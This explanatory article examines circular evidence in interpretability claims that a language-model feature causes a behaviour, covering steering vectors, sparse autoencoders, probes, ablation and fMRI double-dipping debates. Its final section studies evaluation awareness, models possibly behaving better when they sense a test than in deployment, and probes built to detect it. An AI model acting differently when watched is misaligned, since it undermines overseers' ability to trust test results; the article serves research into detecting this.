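# Circular evidence in claims that an internal feature causes a language model's behaviour

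## How is a feature found and then said to cause a behaviour?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes many intermediate numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Researchers in this field often report that an internal feature, with a name such as "fear", "deceit" or "reasoning", causes some behaviour of the model. Such a statement is a feature-causation claim.

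To find a feature, researchers usually write prompts meant to bring out the concept, or have another language model write them, and look for the feature that responds. Some then test the feature on the same prompts, or close variants, even though they chose it because it responded to them. Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping, which means using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. A circular test supports the claim less than its results appear to, and how much less depends on how the researchers found the feature. It does not show that the claim is false or that the model lacks the concept.

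### Activations and directions

A model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers that each change it a little. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because experiments on it take little compute, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Recording activations is trivial, as *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) notes, but interpreting them is hard.

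Most attempts to read activations look for directions, which are fixed vectors with as many entries as the activation. The dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products, measures how far the activation points in that direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect this to be useful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reduces the hypothesis to two statements, that a model combines concepts by adding their directions and that it represents a stronger concept by a longer vector. There is decent support for the weak version, that this holds for some concepts, but the strong version, that it holds for all of them, is false for some models.

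A feature is a direction, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder (explained below), with a human-readable name. A calculation produces the direction, and a person or, more recently, another model supplies the name.

### Two ways of finding a feature

Suppose someone wants a direction for formality. They need a contrast set, which is a set of prompts or texts in two halves, one meant to contain the concept and one meant to lack it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example pair. The formal prompt asks for a professional email summarising quarterly performance, and the informal one asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The researchers run the model on both halves, average the activations in each half, and subtract one average from the other:

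$$v_{\ell} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_{\ell}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_{\ell}(x)$$

Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two halves, $h_{\ell}(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for text $x$, and $v_{\ell}$ is the resulting direction, the difference of means. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use this formula and average $h_{\ell}(x)$ over all the tokens of a response. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) instead takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) takes it at the token that carries the answer.

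The subtraction cancels whatever the two halves share and keeps everything in which they differ on average, including unintended differences. In the formality pair, both the tone and the medium (an email or a text message) change. If the tone shifts the average activation by $c$ and the medium shifts it by $m$, the formula returns $c + m$, and this sum alone doesn't determine $c$ or $m$. The medium is a confound, a property that varies with the concept in the dataset and could explain the result instead.

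The other method starts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few units out of many thousands. Each unit $i$ has its own direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$, and for any one activation most of the strengths are zero:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

An SAE's reconstruction of a model's activations loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-unit SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

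An SAE's units come without names, so researchers use a contrast set to find the interesting ones. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set the procedure out clearly before going on to test what it finds. They run the SAE on reasoning texts and on other texts, and for each text they note the unit's highest strength at any token. Then they compute Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

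$$d_i^{\text{Cohen}} = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,+} - \bar a_i^{\,-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar a_i^{\,+}$ is the unit's average over the reasoning texts and $\bar a_i^{\,-}$ is its average over the rest. A value of 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Ma and colleagues rank every unit by this value and keep the top 100 as candidates. Only the highest strength in each text counts, so a unit that responds to a single word can rank near the top if that word appears in most of the reasoning texts and few of the others.

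Picking an existing SAE unit is safer in one respect than building a direction from the contrast set, because the contrast set cannot affect the unit's direction. But researchers still rank thousands of units to find the ones that best separate these particular texts. The units available also depend on the SAE's training data. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack a good unit for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one.

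### Probing, steering and ablation

With a candidate in hand, researchers have three standard things to do with it.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from a model's activations $h$. For example, someone labels statements as true or false, and training finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make $w \cdot h + b$ positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the probe then labels new statements correctly, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and that they can easily pick up accidental patterns because activations have so many dimensions. They recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses.

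Steering means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. If the model now shows more of the behaviour, researchers usually take the direction to be sufficient for it.

When a feature is called "sufficient" for a behaviour, this tends to mean that steering with it produces the behaviour on average. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews evidence that steering that works across a dataset often has no effect on individual prompts, or has the opposite of the intended effect. Steering in any direction may also disrupt the model. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, steered three models while they answered school exam questions. In many cases, especially with the small model Qwen3-4B, answers got worse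 whether the steering was towards a trait or towards its opposite. If "humorous" and "serious" steering both make answers worse, the decline under "humorous" steering is weak evidence about humour.

Ablation removes the direction. With $r$ scaled to length one, the formula is:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\, r$$

The term $(h \cdot r)\,r$ is the part of the activation that lies along $r$. The dot product of the new activation with $r$ is $h \cdot r - (h \cdot r)(r \cdot r) = 0$, so later layers receive an activation with no component along that direction. If the behaviour disappears, researchers usually take the direction to be necessary for it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both formulas to the direction for refusing requests, and describes the two interventions as tests of whether the direction is relevant, not as proof that the direction mediates refusal.

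In an experiment by Munigety, units that fired very selectively mattered much less to the model's behaviour than their selectivity would suggest. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. It preferred the right name every time, by an average margin of 3.73 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). Munigety trained an SAE and found units that responded very strongly to one particular name. Ablating such a unit cut the margin for that name by 0.7 logits, so the unit had a specific effect. Yet after Munigety ablated fifteen of these units at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right.

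### One pipeline from start to finish

Much of the current work on character traits uses a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name persona vectors. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it in *PERSONA* and described their procedure in enough detail to follow. They wanted vectors in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for ten traits, the two ends of each of the Big Five personality dimensions.

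1. The recipe starts from a short description of the trait. "Outgoing", for instance, covers being socially energetic, talkative and assertive.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair brings the trait out and the other suppresses it. The same model writes forty questions likely to reveal the trait, and a rubric for scoring the answers.
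3. Qwen answers twenty of the questions under both kinds of system prompt while the researchers record its activations.
4. The researchers subtract the average activation of the trait-suppressing answers from that of the trait-expressing ones. The result is the persona vector.
5. Qwen answers the other twenty questions with the vector added to its activations. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, applies the rubric and gives each answer a score from 0 to 100.

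Some versions filter the responses before averaging. Wu and Henriksson kept a response only if GPT-4.1-mini scored it at 50 or more both for showing the trait and for coherence. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar filter, but its pipeline uses the unfiltered set if fewer than five responses pass on either side, which happened for one trait, "evil".

These are the steering scores that Feng and colleagues report for five of their ten traits:

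| Trait | α = −1 | Unsteered | α = +1 | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

For careless, outgoing and nervous, the effect is large and in the expected direction. Dependable has no room to rise, and self-interested barely moves, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. These results seem to be good evidence that the vectors have some effect, and they probably do. How well they support the vectors' names depends on three details of the procedure.

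One concern is that a single model wrote the instructions that produced the vector, the questions that tested it and the rubric that graded it. If Claude's idea of "outgoing" relied heavily on exclamation marks, all three would share that bias and the vector would score very well. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Claude Sonnet 4 even writes the one-sentence definition of the trait. Feng and colleagues also tested vectors built from other writers' prompts. On PersonalityBench, a benchmark from a different research group, vectors built from Claude's prompts averaged 9.60 out of 10, and those built from a tiny Qwen model's prompts averaged 8.93. So the method does not depend on one writer, although different writers can still share a stereotype.

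Feng and colleagues kept twenty questions out of the calculation of the vector but used them to choose the layer. They tried layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, scored each on the held-out questions, and chose layer 20, where the ten traits averaged 71.4. The next best layer scored 56.9 and the unsteered model about 49. They then reported steering results on the same questions. These questions were therefore not held out in the strict sense, which requires keeping data out of every step in which someone chooses the feature, the layer or the steering strength.

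Layer 20 scored highest for eight of the ten traits, so luck in picking among five layers probably explains little of the result. Still, almost half of its lead over the second-best layer comes from "careless" alone, which scored 84.4 at layer 20 and below 18 at every other layer tried. The table alone doesn't show that its most impressive row depends so heavily on the choice of layer.

Feng and colleagues worried that a language model might be a poor grader of another language model, so they had three human experts rate 200 of the responses. The scores from GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.91 on average. This check establishes whether the steered text reads as outgoing to people, but not whether the model itself uses the vector to represent an outgoing person.

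Other teams make these choices differently. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 275 roles from 240 shared questions, and tested steering with separate questions and a different judge. They worked at a middle layer by default. Wu and Henriksson also fixed the layer in advance, near the middle of each model, without tuning it for each trait. *How Far Can You Steer?*, from November 2026, has separate validation and test sets, and another set of prompts unlike those used to build the vectors.

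Zeng and colleagues ran the recipe on 53 traits. They acknowledge that they did not test random vectors of equal length or directions built by the same procedure with scrambled labels. Their hardest case was "evil" in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write evil answers and so left one half of the contrast set empty. They took the vector from a variant that someone had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous and added it to the original model, whose evil score then averaged 61.6 at the best setting. Without the controls, nobody can tell how much of that score is specific to evil and how much comes from adding a large vector in an unusual direction.

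### Whether the name fits

Psychologists faced the naming problem long before language models existed. They can't observe anxiety or mathematical ability directly, so they rely on tests, and a test may measure something other than what it is named after. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic account of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske divided the evidence for it into convergent evidence, which is agreement with different measurements of the same concept, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of agreement with measurements of other concepts.

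Suppose a school tests arithmetic with long word problems. If the test measures arithmetic, pupils who do well on it should also do well at sums read aloud and at counting out change, which would be convergent evidence. Their scores should not follow their reading ability just as closely. If they do, the test may mainly measure reading, and adding more word problems won't reveal this because every word problem requires reading.

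The same two requirements apply to a "fear" feature. It should respond to fear in stories, in chat messages and in reports that never use the word, and it should respond much less to sadness, to the mere mention of danger, or to any format the fear prompts share. Some steering papers now include similar checks. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* includes a set of prompts only if steering a behaviour changes the judge's score for that behaviour, and changes it at least 1.5 times as much as the score for any other behaviour. This is a kind of discriminant evidence, but it also restricts the study to prompts on which the vectors had already worked.

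Feng and colleagues held the "outgoing" vector at a constant strength and varied the strength of the "compassionate" vector. The agreeableness score moved by about 5.3 points per unit of strength, and the extraversion score by about 0.6. The result is clean, but it covers only one pair out of ten vectors. It shows how the vectors affect the model's answers, but not what they respond to when the model reads a text.

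### Three claims in one sentence

"The fear feature makes the model refuse" is a short sentence with three claims in it, and each needs its own evidence.

The feature has to exist, meaning that activation along some direction or in some unit differs reliably between two kinds of text, including texts not used to find it. A probe tested on new data can show this, and it is the easiest of the three requirements to establish.

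A feature labelled "fear" must track fear, not the topic, length or layout of the prompts written about fear. Showing this requires convergent evidence, that the feature responds to fear in other kinds of text, and discriminant evidence, that it doesn't respond to the same topic, length or layout when fear is absent. More prompts from the same source add very little.

And the feature has to cause the behaviour. Here steering and ablation come in, with control directions for comparison.

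Any of these can hold while another fails. Munigety's name units exist and seem to be correctly named, but the model hardly needs them. The formality vector could be a real direction with a real effect on the text, but have the wrong name. If it mostly represents "email", then adding it will make the model write text that looks like email, a judge will mark the text as formal, and the experimenters will report that the formality feature causes formal writing.

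## Where does the circularity enter, and what does it do to the numbers?

Mistaking "email" for "formality" is one of three problems that people call circular, and each needs a different remedy.

In a statistical circle, the same samples are used to select a feature and then to test it, so chance patterns that helped the feature get selected also help it pass the test. In a definitional circle, the test samples may be new, but they come from the same dataset, and that dataset is the only definition of the concept. If every formal text in it is an email, every formal text in the test is an email too, and a feature that detects emails could pass as one that detects formality. In an evaluative circle, the grading isn't independent of what is being graded. The same model family may write the prompts and judge the outputs, or researchers may choose the layer and steering strength that produce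 the most of a behaviour and then report that amount.

A single study can contain all three. The statistical circle is the best understood, largely because neuroscientists argued about it in public in 2009.

### Double dipping in brain imaging

A functional MRI (fMRI) scanner records activity in roughly 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers often search for the voxels that respond to a stimulus such as faces, then report how strongly those voxels respond. Ma and colleagues ranked SAE units in much the same way.

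*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) reviewed all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. It found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to judge. It did not conclude that those 57 papers were wrong. A paper's main claim may not depend on the circular analysis, and the distortion may be small.

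It can also be very large, as they showed with data from volunteers who looked at pictures of objects. In one task the volunteers judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to pick voxels whose responses differed between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy. They repeated the analysis on random numbers and got equally good results.

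When they picked the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. So the task result was an artefact, and the object result was real but exaggerated. The original analysis had separate training and test runs, and a reader could easily have taken it for a clean design, but it had used the test runs to pick the voxels. Anyone who ranks SAE units on a whole contrast set before splitting the prompts makes the same mistake.

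Discover's *Voodoo Neuroscience Revisited* quotes the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler describing an episode that had helped make them suspicious. One team had reported that individual voxels in face-selective brain regions had stable preferences for particular stimuli. Another team applied the same analysis to voxels from the nasal cavity and found similar preferences. The first team quickly accepted the criticism.

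*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined studies that linked brain activity to personality, some of which reported correlations above 0.8. That is higher than the reliability of either measurement should allow. Vul, Harris and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles, and more than half acknowledged that they had calculated a correlation for every voxel and averaged only the ones that passed a threshold.

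This drew replies. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the argument overstated and said it amounted to two points the field already knew. The statistician Nicole Lazar, in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009), described the problem as ordinary selection bias, not new or specific to brain scans.

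Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, a study has 20 subjects, and the researchers fix ten brain regions in advance by anatomy. Each region has a 13% chance of reaching a strict significance threshold (p < 0.005), and the regions that reach it show an average correlation of 0.69. Reporting only the significant correlations therefore inflates them even when nobody has double dipped in the usual sense.

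In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), the original critics, Vul, Harris and colleagues, noted that even defenders of existing practice had conceded that it inflated correlations. The remaining dispute was over how much it did so and whether anyone had taken the numbers literally. Of 78 correlations above 0.74, the critics' rough ceiling for a plausible value, 66 came from circular analyses. The critics knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the variance explained from 66% to 31%.

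A year later, five researchers from both sides answered the same list of questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010). Thomas Nichols thought that circularity caused very few false positives but often exaggerated effect sizes. Vul guessed that a third to a half of published fMRI papers had some slight distortion, and that few results were pure noise. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that a related kind of circular reasoning, which presents existing knowledge as new discovery, affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade.

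The neuroscientists' disagreement matters for language models because claims that a feature causes a behaviour usually rely on effect sizes. A researcher who picks the unit with the largest Cohen's d and then quotes that d as evidence is using the kind of number that both sides agreed was biased.

### What selection does to pure noise

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 units and none of them has anything to do with fear. Someone writes 50 fear prompts and 50 neutral ones and calculates Cohen's d for every unit. The true value is zero each time, but the group averages differ a little by chance. The standard error of d, its typical distance from the true value, is about

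$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}} = 0.2$$

Among 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest is on average about 4 standard deviations above the mean. So the best unit will have a d of about 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is a large effect by convention, but its expected d on fresh prompts is 0. The top 100 units will average about 0.57, and each will look like a moderately good fear feature.

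Real SAE units are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these figures are only approximate, but they still help in interpreting published results. Ma and colleagues report that their top 100 units had an average d between 0.675 and 1.043, depending on the model, layer and dataset. With 50 texts on each side, the low end of that range would be barely above noise. A larger contrast set is an easy remedy for this statistical circularity. With 1,000 texts on each side, the standard error would be 0.045 and the top 100 noise units would average only 0.13, so chance could not explain the reported results.

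*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a formal correction called Model-X knockoffs. The method gives every feature a synthetic decoy that relates to the other features in the same way but carries no extra information about the label, and keeps only the features that clearly outperform their decoys. The paper reports 129 discoveries and says at most 10% are false positives, but the method limits only the average share of false positives over repeated experiments, so the share in any one list can be higher.

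The inflation can be far greater for a difference of means, because the prompts determine the direction itself. Let the activations be pure noise with $p = 4096$ independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let there be $n = 50$ prompts in each half. In every dimension, the two averages differ by a random amount with variance $2/n$. The squares add up over the dimensions, so the length of the difference vector $v$ is about

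$$\lVert v \rVert \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4096}{50}} \approx 12.8$$

If we measure how far each of the 100 activations points along $v$, the gap between the averages of the two halves is exactly the length of $v$, while the spread within each half is still about 1. The halves are therefore about 12.8 standard deviations apart and do not overlap, even though the labels mean nothing. New activations are independent of $v$, so the expected gap on fresh data is 0.

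Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, because many of their 4,096 numbers rise and fall together, and so the inflation is smaller. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the independent axes of the data, the in-sample gap becomes

$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{2k}{n}}, \qquad k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $k$ is the effective number of dimensions. It equals 4,096 when all the variances are equal and falls towards 1 as a single axis dominates. With $k = 100$ and 50 prompts per half, noise still gives a gap of 2 standard deviations. That corresponds to an AUROC (the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one) of about 0.92, which many researchers would consider a good result.

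A trained probe makes the problem worse because it can adjust every weight to fit the data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a flat boundary can always separate 100 points in a 100-dimensional space, however they are labelled. A probe trained on 4,096-dimensional activations can therefore fit any labelling of 100 prompts, so its accuracy on those prompts is no evidence that the activations encode the feature.

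### Why a random split leaves the definitional circle intact

The standard remedy is to split the prompts at random, find the feature on one part and test it on the other. This guards against chance findings, because the noise in one part does not recur in the other. But anything the prompt writer did consistently, on purpose or not, is in both parts.

In the formality example, the difference of means was $c + m$, the shift from tone plus the shift from medium. Suppose the two shifts point in unrelated directions, with a size of 0.5 standard deviations for tone and 2 for medium, and there are enough prompts for luck to add almost nothing. These are the scores the direction would get on three sets of fresh texts:

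| Fresh test texts | Gap (standard deviations) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Formal emails against informal text messages | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Formal emails against informal emails | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Formal text messages against informal emails | −1.82 | 0.10 |

A random split measures the top row. That number is free of double dipping, and it would stay about the same on a million more prompts from the same source. Yet this "formality" feature barely separates formal emails from informal ones, and it usually ranks an informal email above a formal text message. Writing more prompts in the same way only gives a more precise estimate of $c + m$. The knockoff method has the same limit. If the formal texts are all emails, a unit that responds to emails counts as a true discovery.

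Klaus Fiedler made a broader version of this point about psychology in *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* (2011). Researchers select stimuli, task settings and favourable conditions as well as voxels. Someone who tries fear prompts until they get a clear response has done some selecting before any formal analysis starts.

Several recent interpretability papers split their data, which protects against circularity to different degrees. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses 250 prompts in each of seven domains for every model. It finds the features with the first 200 pairs of answers in each domain and holds out the last 50 prompts. This avoids double dipping, but every holdout prompt comes from a domain that the search had already covered. The paper also uses a separate set of 400 evaluation prompts without the persona instructions from the search, which is a more demanding test.

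*Anatomy of Post-Training* warns that its significance statistic may overstate the evidence when examples share topics, templates or sources. It therefore divides the examples into even and odd rows and keeps an effect only if it has the same sign in both. This is a weak filter, because on pure noise independent halves agree in sign half the time. The paper can also rank effects by the smaller of the two values, which is stricter. Neither step protects against a confound, because the even and odd rows come from the same sources.

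In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, five neuroscientists answer that what makes two datasets independent depends on the claim. A second scan of the same person is enough for a claim about that person, but most of them wanted scans of different people for a claim about people in general. Prompts made from one template are rather like repeated scans of one person.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, runs its causal tests on 12 pairs of personas for each type of identity, with 20 questions per pair. It calculates significance from the 12 pairs rather than the 240 results, because answers within a pair share the same personas and their quirks. The study also uses three prompt templates to choose where to look in the model and a fourth to score that choice. Quirks of wording in the first three therefore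 don't raise the score, but a confound shared by all four still would.

### When the choice of setting or judge favours the answer

Suppose a researcher has a fixed direction and a previously unused set of questions, and tries steering at several layers and strengths. If none of the settings has a real effect, the best of 5 will still average about 1.2 standard errors above zero, and the best of 30 about 2. Reporting the best setting's score on the same questions presents this chance gain as an effect of steering. Feng and colleagues chose their layer this way.

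*Readable, Faithful, Used* searched 1,089 candidate locations. If the locations were independent, the best would score more than 3 standard errors above zero by chance. The study accounts for this partly with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns the entire search and records the best score. The real best score has to beat these shuffled best scores, which were selected in the same way. The study's headline numbers come from held-out data, not from the data used to select the winning location.

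A third set of questions solves the problem of choosing the layer, but it doesn't help when the judge shares the prompt writer's stereotype of the concept. The circularity in the evaluation then hides the circularity in the definition, because the judge is the only person or model that might have objected to the stereotype.

A judge can also mistake damaged output for the concept being tested. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) looked for SAE units behind style and emotion, using a panel of five language models to judge the steered text. The judges labelled incoherent text as "confusion" because they had to choose a label and that emotion fitted, not because they were biased towards the researchers' hypothesis. Any unit that broke the model when steered could therefore pass as a cause of confusion, so the paper calls steering with random units a non-negotiable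 control.

### Labels checked against their own examples

People who use SAEs often start without a concept in mind. They take a unit, collect the texts on which it fires most strongly, ask a language model what those texts have in common, and use the answer as the unit's label. If they then check the label against the same texts, they learn nothing from the match, since the label came from those texts. *Case Study*, an assessment of SAE features on the website Mechanistic Validity, calls this circular and lists what would be better evidence. For example, a "deception" unit should not fire on sarcasm or fiction.

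Testing a feature's label on fresh texts from the same collection may not be enough to reveal that the label is wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model. On one dataset, the sentences that activated it most looked like song titles. On 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. A test on randomly held-out sentences from the first dataset would probably have confirmed the wrong label. The paper therefore distinguishes directions that represent a concept within one dataset from those that represent it everywhere, and recommends testing on several datasets.

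*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a better design. The examples for writing a label come from one set of articles and the examples for testing it come from another, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. The label writer sees weak activations as well as the strongest ones. Qwen and Mistral, two models from different companies, each write labels and test the other's. The tester predicts from the label alone whether the unit fires on an excerpt. Some excerpts are hard negatives, on which a similar unit fires but the labelled unit does not. Without hard negatives, a label as vague as "words about food" could do well for a unit that responds only to cheese.

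Even a test on new texts can mislead if its items give the answer away. In fuzzing, a common format, a judge sees a label and an excerpt with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on tokens where the unit fires. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored runs of this test on units from GPT-2 small. The correctly marked excerpts had 1.9 marks on average and the incorrectly marked ones had 3.6. A simple rule that counted the marks and ignored the label had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of excerpt) of 0.969, while the language-model judges, which had the label, reached 0.838. The judges may not have been counting marks, but because a rule can score this well without the label, a good score on such a test does not prove that the label helped them.

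### Features of the data and features of the model

All the checks so far test whether a feature tracks a property of the text, but a feature may pass them and still play no part in what the model does. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe patterns in the activation values, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

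Activations are transformed versions of the input, so they carry over many patterns that the model doesn't use. The post describes a hypothetical network that receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, which always lie on some complicated curve in the data, but treats them as unrelated. A researcher who studies the activations will find the curve and may well think it important, although nothing in the network depends on it.

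In another of the post's examples, a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four units will learn one unit for each combination, because its training rewards having few active units. Each object then activates one unit, whereas separate units for colour and shape would require two. The "red square" unit would pass every test of its label, even though the model has no red-square variable.

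Experiments on untrained networks show this problem in practice. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of the Pythia language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the activations, and had a version of Llama 3.1 write and score the labels. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the randomised versions overlapped with those for the trained one. The scores differed more in small models. As a control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise, and the scores fell to around chance.

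The likely reason is that a random network still responds differently to different words, so an SAE can find a unit that fires on one word, and a language model can easily describe that unit. Heap and colleagues found that units from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while units from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. So the trained models did have something the randomised ones lacked, but the label score did not measure it.

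*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found voxels that apparently predicted the emotional content. The paper runs an equivalent test on a randomly initialised BERT, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some correlations between the network's activations and the reviews' sentiment pass the usual significance threshold, and a probe predicts sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations, as it did for the salmon. The harder cases are results that easily beat chance but do not beat those from the same analysis of a random network.

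Those cases need a different comparison, so the paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. Twenty copies are enough for a result to reach p < 0.05. A feature that does better in the trained network than in all the copies depends on something the model learned, but later layers may not use it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a useful predictor need not correspond to any variable the model uses, and that finding out requires changing the activations and observing the effect.

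## Does the feature track the concept, or the format and topic of the prompts?

The formality example is invented, but the same problem has come up in AI safety research on evaluation awareness, which is a model's sense that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use (deployment), its test results are misleading, so several research groups have looked for evaluation awareness in activations.

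Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They computed a difference of means from each of six contrast sets at all 80 layers and kept the best layer for each set. Their preferred direction came from a contrast set in which a user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated and the model answers yes or no. This direction separated testing prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for a count of special characters, and 0.517 for a random direction. They concluded that it had picked up real features of evaluation awareness, not spurious correlations. It also classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception-testing datasets as tests, which suggested to them that these datasets look artificial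 to the model.

Their own examples suggest that the probe may instead have been responding to format or topic. The prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and some real user requests scored as test-like when they resembled benchmark maths problems.

### Separating the test from its format

Benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates, and ordinary requests usually don't. A probe that has learned to recognise multiple-choice questions will therefore look like a probe for evaluation awareness on most available data. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the context (test or ordinary use) and the format (benchmark template or free text) independently, which gives four kinds of prompt:

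- Test questions in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard sets of knowledge, science and arithmetic problems.
- Ordinary requests in free text were the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of real chats.
- Test items in free text were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.
- Ordinary requests in benchmark format were ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

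The probes could have separated benchmark questions from ShareGPT messages by length, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message had 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The probes were logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation at the last token of the prompt.

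One probe had the usual training, on benchmark questions against ordinary requests. The other had training examples from all four groups. These are the shares of prompts that each one labelled "evaluation" at layer 24:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
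| Ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the figures for benchmark questions and ordinary requests are weak evidence of what the probe detects, because they come from the prompts it was trained on. The rewritten requests and conversational test items are the real test. The probe labelled nearly all the rewritten requests as evaluation and none of the conversational test items, as a format detector would. The result hardly changed between layers 8 and 31.

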